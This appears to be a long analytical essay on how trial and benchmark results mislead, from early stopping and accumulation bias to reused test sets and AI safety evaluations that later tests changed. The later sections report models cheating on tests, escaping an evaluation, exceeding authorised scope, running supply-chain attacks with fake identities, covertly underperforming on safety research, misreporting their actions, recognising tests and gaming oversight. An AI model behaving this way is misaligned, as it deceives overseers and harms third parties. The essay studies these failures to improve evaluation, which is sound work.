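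Trials can also exaggerate effects without stopping early. Patra and Jha cite an estimate from 23,551 randomised trials that, at the p-values most often reported as significant, effects are exaggerated on average and 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. A Bayesian would reduce a surprisingly large estimate from any small trial. For example, if the prior for the drug's effect is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, an estimate with a standard error of 4 points should be halved, whether the trial stopped early or ended as planned.

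### When early success attracts more trials

Early results also influence whether anyone runs another trial. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) examines how this affects meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies. The usual tests assume that the number of studies does not depend on their results. In practice, researchers are more likely to run further studies after a promising first result than after a disappointing one, which may end the line of research.

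They call the resulting distortion accumulation bias. Unlike publication bias, which comes from studies that were done but not published, accumulation bias would exist even if researchers published everything, because the missing studies were never done. The series as a whole is biased even though each follow-up study is unbiased on its own.

If 1,000 useless treatments are each tested once, about 25 will have significantly favourable results by luck, and another 25 will have significantly unfavourable ones. In ter Schure and Grünwald's example, all of the treatments with favourable results get a second study, none of those with unfavourable results do, and one in ten of the remaining 950 do, which makes 95. So 25 of the 120 treatments with a second study, or 21%, began with a lucky success, compared with 2.5% of all the treatments.

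They assume that, later in a series, a favourable result always leads to another study and an inconclusive one leads to another 2% of the time. A meta-analysis at the usual 5% level then has the following false positive rates.

| Studies in the series | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 53% |

ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme probabilities to make the effect easy to see. Only about five of the 1,000 treatments would ever reach a third study, so false conclusions from three-study series would be rare overall. But a doctor who looks up such a series sees only the treatments that got that far, and for useless treatments among them the error rate is 23%.

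Subtracting the average bias is not enough to fix the test, because selection also changes the shape of the distribution. With three studies, the false positive rate is 23%, but the shift in the average would by itself produce a rate of only 18%. In any case, nobody knows the real probability that a given result will lead to another study. Researchers could avoid the bias by planning new trials without looking at old ones, but this would waste money and expose patients to trials whose questions had already been answered.

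As a remedy, ter Schure and Grünwald propose multiplying likelihood ratios across studies. If the decision to run another study depends only on results already in the record, its probability cancels out of the ratio, as with any noninformative stopping rule. A useless treatment then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 in its favour, whatever rule researchers use to decide whether to continue. The 5% limit holds across all 1,000 treatments taken together, including those with only one study. Misleading ratios can be more common among the few that reach a third study, and a reader who wants the probability that one of those treatments works still needs a prior. The method also requires every completed study to be available, so it does not solve publication bias.

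### From drugs to chatbots

Accumulation bias could easily arise in safety testing. Suppose a second team tests a chatbot only if it refused all 99 dangerous requests in the first batch, and passes it if it fails at most once across both batches. If every chatbot went through both batches, one that fails on 3% of dangerous requests would pass 1.7% of the time. But among such chatbots that reach the second batch, 20% pass, because none of them failed in the first. Anyone judging the combined result needs to know why the second test took place.

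Developers may also do the opposite, testing again after a failure and stopping after a clean run. The last result then tends to be too good, for the same reason that the result of a trial stopped at a high point does. Pooling the results can help if all the tests are of the same checkpoint, as it does for drug trials.

Pooling is less useful once the developer retrains the model. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, even if the patients differ, so later trials can correct a lucky early estimate. Tests of a new checkpoint do not directly correct a lucky result for the old one. A worse result is also harder to interpret, because it could mean that the first result was lucky or that training made the model less safe. To check, the developer can give the same new prompts to both saved checkpoints. If the old checkpoint now fails about as often as the new one, the first result was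 probably lucky. If only the new checkpoint does badly on a large enough set of prompts, training is the more likely cause.

Medical trials also have an ethical reason to stop early that chatbot tests usually lack. Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney defended early stopping with the example of a trial in oesophageal cancer, which stopped recruiting after 90 patients whose results could be assessed. Three years later, 30% of the patients who had received chemotherapy and radiotherapy were alive, compared with none of those who had received radiotherapy alone. Continuing to assign patients to radiotherapy alone would have led to more deaths. When a chatbot has passed its first 99 prompts and is awaiting release, running another 500 usually takes only computing time and a short delay.

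## Records of AI benchmarks: scores that changed on retesting

Most public claims about what AI models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. By the time someone retests a model, the model, the way of running it and the benchmark may all have changed. If the score changes on retesting, the developer may have originally reported the best of many attempts on the same questions, or the later tester may have run a different version of the model or given it less computing power. The benchmark may also have contained errors that caused good answers to be marked wrong or bad answers to be marked right.

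### Choosing the best of several attempts

The winner's curse can occur without dishonesty or any change in the model. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of the instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, and the chatbot fails on 3% of dangerous requests whichever version it uses. The developer tests each version on 99 new prompts. A typical version fails about three times, but the best of the ten fails only 0.7 times on average, an apparent failure rate of 0.7%. There is a 40% chance that at least one version has no failures. If the developer adopts the best version and tests it on another 99 prompts, it should expect about three failures again.

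The bias grows with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets longer. It is smaller if every version is tested on the same prompts, because an easy set then raises all their scores, and smaller still if one version really is much better than the rest.

Someone who uses earlier scores to choose later answers can inflate the result much further. For example, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 200 sets of coin-toss answers to a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The entrant then keeps the roughly 100 sets that score above 50% and answers each question the way most of those sets did. The best single set scores about 54%, but the combined answers score about 60%. The entrant would still get only about half of any new questions right. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions,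 where entrants submit repeatedly and see a score each time. A simple correction for the number of attempts is not enough here, because each new attempt depends on the earlier scores.

### Limiting what a test set gives away

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by at least a fixed step, and rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 5 points, nearly all of the 200 coin-toss sets would get the same reply, so the entrant could not tell which ones to combine. But the Ladder also hides small improvements from honest entrants. Blum and Hardt report that it withstood practical attacks and worked well on real entries from a competition on the website Kaggle.

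An entrant with several accounts can get around some of this, because each account has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many.

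The reusable holdout solves a more general problem. A holdout is data that a developer keeps out of training and uses to check a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, presents an algorithm called Thresholdout that handles the developer's queries about the holdout. When the developer queries a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the training figure. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering queries once the budget runs out.

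Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 70% on the training data. If it scores 69% on the holdout, the developer will usually see 70% and learn almost nothing about the holdout. If it scores 60%, the developer will see something close to 60% and use up one unit of the budget. The developer therefore uses up the holdout's budget only when a model overfits the training data.

The guarantee comes from research on privacy. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, shows that if an analysis reveals very little about any single record, it is also unlikely to fit chance patterns in the data set.

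Both methods work only if someone keeps the answers secret. They cannot protect a public benchmark, because a developer with the questions and answers can calculate as many scores as it likes.

### New photographs for old image tests

ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs that recognise objects. Many teams had reported scores on the same test photographs, so the winner's curse seemed likely to have inflated those scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, tested this by building new test sets that followed the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

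The drops were large, but they did not follow the pattern that overfitting would produce. The designers of the newest programs had the most published scores to learn from, so if reusing the tests had inflated scores, those programs should have lost the most on new photographs. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each additional point on the old tests went with more than one additional point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore suggested that the new photographs were slightly harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the ImageNet drop to noise in how Recht's team had selected the photographs, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

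So the early scores were poor predictions of accuracy on new photographs but good evidence about which program was better. I would not extend this to every benchmark, because these image programs were designed largely by people, whereas a developer can now have software try hundreds of prompts on the same questions.

### Correcting a score after a search for prompts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study searches of this kind. In their setting, a program tries out instructions or worked examples for a language model and keeps a shortlist of candidates. The usual report then scores every candidate on one pool of questions and gives the highest score. Their alternative, SIREN, takes the shortlist as fixed and splits the pool in half at random, ten times over. In each split, one half of the questions sets a weight for each candidate, and the other half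 measures performance. If sₖ is candidate k's score on the first half and tₖ its score on the second, the result for that split is

Y = Σ wₖ · tₖ, where wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ).

SIREN reports the average of Y over the ten splits. The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leading candidate. To get a confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the questions many times, accounting for each question's effect on both the weights and the measured performance. This doesn't require repeating the search.

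In simulations, this smooth weighting made the intervals more reliable. When each split used only the top candidate, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, because a few questions could change which one came top when candidates were nearly tied. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

The experiments with real models tested mathematics and law questions on eleven models, using two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. For mathematics with random search, the usual report was on average 3.06 points above the reference value, and it correctly showed whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases. SIREN was on average within 0.01 points of the reference value and was correct in 42 of the 44 cases.

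That comparison greatly exaggerates the winner's curse. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's own rule, which picks a candidate at random according to the weights, and the experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 40% and the others 30%, the best gets a weight of only 11%, and SIREN reports about 31%. A developer who releases the best candidate would get 40%, so the difference is not due to luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with how its own rule performed on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the usual report and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. The intervals are useful to a developer who plans to follow SIREN's rule, but one who will release a single winner can score it once on questions not used to choose it.

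### OpenAI's o3 and the model it released

A score can also fall because the second tester tested something different. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original and very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved around 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025 and found a score closer to 10%.

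Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed the model more computation per problem, or run it on a different set of problems, since OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch's had 290. The difference in problems cannot explain the whole gap if Epoch's set included all of OpenAI's, because a model that solved 25% of the 180 would have solved 45 problems, which is 15.5% of 290 even if it failed every new one.

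Others said that the model itself had changed. BusinessGhana reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model tuned for chat and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, as *Behind the Numbers* (2025) notes, but the higher score became the headline.

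The 25% may therefore have been correct for the model and computing power OpenAI used in December, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get four months later. No outsider can say how much of the gap came from each cause, because that would require running both versions on the same problems with the same computation. Epoch had faced the same difficulty with a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as giving similar reasons for its different result and saying it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

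### Coding tests that rejected good code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

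OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features the description did not request. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score about 84%, so the leading models had almost no room left to improve legitimately.

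The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, which means they had seen those problems in training. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

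OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch for its public dashboard, expecting a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, confirmed by a researcher, found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

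The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With about 30% of the tasks broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so not all of them were impossible. Tests that accept incomplete work would explain some of these passes. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%. The earlier audit was unlikely to find tests like these, because it looked only at problems that a model had often failed.

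### Errors in FrontierMath

The benchmark behind the o3 dispute also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, so the errors affected 147 of the original 350, or 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. One would expect this if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Such an error lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the weak model would have failed the problem anyway.

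Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected problems, so both may have understated its ability, but the correction does not explain the gap between them. The correction came more than a year after people had drawn conclusions from that gap. Epoch has since rescored some notable models on the corrected problems, so readers can compare old and new models on the same version of the test.

### METR's time horizons

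METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the results of about 230 tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

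Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too flat. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than h, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models it came out too short. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The penalty had generally made the 80% horizons, the lengths at which a model should succeed four times out of five, too short.

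The error was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already stated: the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Other reasonable choices change the estimate more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to a little over 7 hours. METR also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then fall more steeply.

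Cheating caused a much larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
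|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the last figure is far above that. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

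Counting cheating as failure is cautious when a developer wants to boast about what its model can do, but less so when it wants to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

### Which way the corrections went

Later scrutiny did not always make models look worse.

| Problem | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
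| Errors in FrontierMath's problems | Raised scores |
| SWE-bench tests that reject good code | Would raise scores |
| SWE-bench tests that accept incomplete code | Would lower scores |
| SWE-bench solutions seen in training | Would lower scores |
| METR's flattened curves | Lowered recent 50% horizons, generally raised 80% horizons |
| Successes on METR's tasks that relied on cheating | Lowers horizons |

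A correction that raises a model's capability score can show that the model is more dangerous than it seemed. OpenAI says it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer treats a model as safe to release if it completes fewer than half the tasks in a hacking test, and 30% of the tasks are so badly written that nobody can pass them. A model that can do 65% of the sound tasks will score 45.5% and be cleared for release, because the faulty tasks made it look safer than it is.

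Developers also have less reason to look for faults when they got the result they wanted. OpenAI began its first audit when progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, and it examined the problems a model had failed. Auditing a sample of both passes and failures before anyone sees the scores would avoid this bias.

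## Cases: safety verdicts that later tests changed

Safety tests can go wrong in the same ways as benchmarks. Several prominent safety results from 2025 and 2026 looked different after later tests. Some later findings rebutted the earlier conclusion, some undercut it, and others concerned a different version of the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network built for testers to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the range as small and weakly defended. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a newer checkpoint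 completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May, but marks the figure as unconfirmed.

The doubling in successes, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, is weak evidence on its own that ability changed. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, they would split 4 and 5 about 63% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 the other 37%. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. The results are also only 2.5 times as probable under the best-fitting hypothesis with a real change (30% in April and 60% in May) as under a constant rate of 45%. AISI would have needed nearly 50 attempts by each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of that size at the 5% level.

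Other evidence suggested that the newer checkpoint was more capable. Tech Jack Solutions reports that it completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about 3 of 10 attempts, which no other leading model had done. AISI said in May that recent models could complete longer cyber tasks than expected from its earlier trend.

The May result did not overturn the April one. It came from a different checkpoint, and three successes had already shown that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack. Ten failures would have been less conclusive, because AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high.

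By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate weakness for the models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed this fault along with the result. The fault partly weakens the result because the models solved an easier problem than the designers intended, but it does not explain why the later models did better than Sol if Sol had the same advantage.

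### GPT-6 Astra on two tests of staying within scope

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack something without permission. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model's release on 3 September, reported that Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

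OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes the method. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It then planted a second flag in the test infrastructure, which was easier to reach but off limits to the model. At its maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra did so in none of its runs and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of them. Sol's baseline figure is 7 points higher in the system card than in OpenAI's announcement.

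On 28 September AISI published a less favourable result. It had tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra was placed in simulated cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and that AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity. GPT-5.5 never completed one, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

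| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on the planted target | 0% | 55.4% |
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The missing classifiers do not explain why Astra did worse on AISI's test, because OpenAI also ran its test without cyber safeguards. However, the two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. In OpenAI's test, it could take a shortcut through one of two planted services. In AISI's test, it could attack open-source projects on a simulated internet, and it sometimes created fake identities to deceive their developers. The environments also differed, because other language models generated the response to every command Astra gave in AISI's test.

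The two models also ranked in opposite order on the two tests. Sol did far worse than Astra on OpenAI's test, but Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol on AISI's. If both tests measured a single tendency to exceed authorised scope, the same model should have done worse on both. AISI's result therefore contradicts the general claim that Astra stays within its scope, but not the 0% on OpenAI's test. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, saying that a zero on its test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

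Small changes to the instructions also mattered. In another AISI count in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. This fell to 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The gap between 12% and 29.2% is much too large to be due to chance, so AISI probably used different scenarios or counted differently, and the 29.2% figure should not be read as a deterioration.

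The publication dates are also misleading about the order of events. The 29.2% figure appeared more than three weeks after the 0% figure, but AISI had tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI had AISI's first count when it wrote the system card. To readers of the announcement, later evidence seemed to contradict a favourable result, but OpenAI already had evidence on both sides.

OpenAI has better evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. It took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, had each model produce the final turn, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The ratio is similar to that between Mythos Preview's 3 and 6, but with 107 flags, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from each model's chain of thought,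 the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found Astra less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour there, so part of the gap may come from misbehaviour the monitor missed.

### A later finding about safety research

Before the release, AISI had also checked whether Astra would sabotage research on AI safety and found no instances. In November OpenAI reported that, on closely matched coding tasks, Astra completed less of the work when the tasks were described as safety research, often without telling the user that it was holding back. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that there was no evidence the behaviour was strategic. The researcher's simpler explanation was that Astra judged the tasks questionable but avoided refusing them openly.

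OpenAI's finding contradicts the broader conclusion that Astra could be trusted with such research. It is compatible with AISI's result if sabotage means deliberately undermining the research. The finding may also cast doubt on other results, because if Astra quietly does less than researchers asked when they use it to build or run a safety test, they may wrongly conclude that a method does not work or that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before the release, when some of its researchers complained about Astra's work. The controlled comparison showed that these complaints were part of a pattern.

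### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its actions.

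The new model was also less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this benefit against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that gives up at the first obstacle will rarely look for a forbidden way round it, so training that makes a model more persistent can make an earlier safety result obsolete. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures show that GPT-6 Astra's favourable result could not be carried over to the next version, even though the new name suggests a small update, but they do not show that the earlier tests were wrong.

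### Test, fix and retest: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI responded by adjusting the boundary between the high-risk requests the model answers and those it refuses. Mowshowitz describes the decline as partly mitigated.

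Passing the next test after such a repair may not show how general the repair was. Suppose a chatbot fails three of 99 prompts and its developer retrains it. The repair may be general, lowering the failure rate on all dangerous requests from 3% to 0.5%. Or it may be narrow, teaching the chatbot to refuse those three requests while it still fails on 3% of others. If the developer reruns the same 99 prompts, and the chatbot still refuses the 96 it refused before, either repair will produce a perfect score. The score is equally likely under both repairs, which means the likelihood ratio is 1, so a reviewer who thought them equally probable before the test should still think so afterwards.

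A fresh batch of 99 prompts can distinguish the two kinds of repair. They leave the same failure rates as the safe and unsafe chatbots in the earlier examples, so a clean batch favours the general repair by 12.4 to 1. Rerunning the old prompts is still useful, but it only shows whether the repair worked on the known failures.

New prompts can also be too similar to the old ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI generated fixed sets of jailbreaks with automated attackers, and half the prompts came from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Suppose a developer does the same, with 49 prompts from a familiar attacker and 50 from a new one. If a narrow repair stops every attack of the familiar kind, the chatbot has a 22% chance of passing the whole test, and a pass favours the general repair over the narrow one by only about 2.8 to 1. The developer would learn more by drawing all 99 prompts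 from the new attacker.

Comparisons with older models need similar care, because OpenAI's automated attackers had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to score badly. If two equally safe models each fail on their own random 3% of requests, then on a test made of 99 requests that the old model failed, the old model scores zero and the new one refuses about 96. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that low scores for the earlier models are to be expected. Its test with the planted flag has less of this problem, because OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match that test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training.

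The same cycle can begin with ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Passing the new tests was evidence that the repair dealt with the known failures, but the new tests could have missed other failures for the same reason the original tests missed these.

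A repair can also damage something that used to work. A more cautious chatbot may pass a jailbreak test while also refusing legitimate questions, so a developer who moves a refusal boundary has to retest helpfulness too. Earlier passes on other hazards came from the checkpoint before the repair and may not hold for the repaired model. If the developer uses failures on the fresh test to guide another repair, that test is no longer fresh and the developer needs a new one.

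### Evaluation awareness in the 2026 system cards

Testers can most easily detect evaluation awareness when a model mentions it in its chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes an assessment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo had access to a near-final version for three days. At one high setting for reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples showed awareness of being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

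Apollo also found a large improvement on one simulated research task, where Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short. This caution seems right, but the awareness figures do not measure how often Astra would have behaved differently if it had not recognised the test.

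Test awareness was less common in OpenAI's reconstructed coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original work. These rates could not easily explain Astra's lower number of serious flags. If the models had avoided flags in every run where they mentioned being tested, and would otherwise have earned them as often as in other runs, Astra's count would rise from 34 to about 38 and Sol's from 73 to about 75. Excluding tasks where either model mentioned a test still left Astra with about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Neither calculation accounts for runs where a model recognised the test without mentioning it, or for the possibility that Astra recognised the test mainly when it was otherwise most likely to misbehave.

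OpenAI also measures "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model appears to act on this reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. OpenAI suggests treating a test with metagaming much like a test whose questions the model saw in training. Metagaming was significantly more common in the planted-flag test than in the coding tasks, and Astra mostly reasoned about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. If such suspicions made Astra more careful, the 0% overstates how well it would behave elsewhere.

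In AISI's supply-chain test, awareness could have the opposite effect. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence about real attacks. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their scope. A model that attacks whenever it believes the targets are fake will also attack real targets that it mistakes for fake ones. Two months before AISI published its results on Astra, agents in one of its routine evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

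The problem has continued in newer models. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always be aware of being evaluated. The published rates do not establish this, since awareness in GPT-6 Astra ranged from under 10% in one setting to over 50% in another. But he is right to worry that a model may recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol, so the measured rate could fall in future just because the model had stopped mentioning its suspicions.

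### An unfavourable early result: Claude Opus 4

Early results can also be worse than later ones. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably not have worked in practice.

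Anthropic published Apollo's findings in the model's system card. It attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot's willingness to follow its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because Apollo's tests often used this prompt to tell the model to pursue a goal no matter what. Anthropic had also accidentally left out training data meant to make the model resist harmful system prompts. It later reran a few scenarios from Apollo's published research on a newer version, found that it behaved more like other models already in use, and released it.

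Apollo's finding is about the snapshot, so the later result does not rebut it. For the same reason, the finding does not settle whether the released model was safe enough. The retest was some evidence that the model had improved, but Anthropic ran only a few scenarios, chose them from published work and knew what problem it was trying to fix. The evidence would have been much stronger if Apollo had repeated its full assessment on the release candidate and included some new scenarios.

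### What chosen cases cannot show about frequency

All of these cases came to attention because a safety result changed, seemed to change or failed to carry over to a new model, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens. Suppose developers publish 200 favourable safety results in a year and later tests reverse six of them. If other teams retested all 200, the reversal rate is 3%. If they retested only ten, the rate is 60% among those ten and unknown for the rest. A reader who knows only about the six reversals cannot tell which happened.

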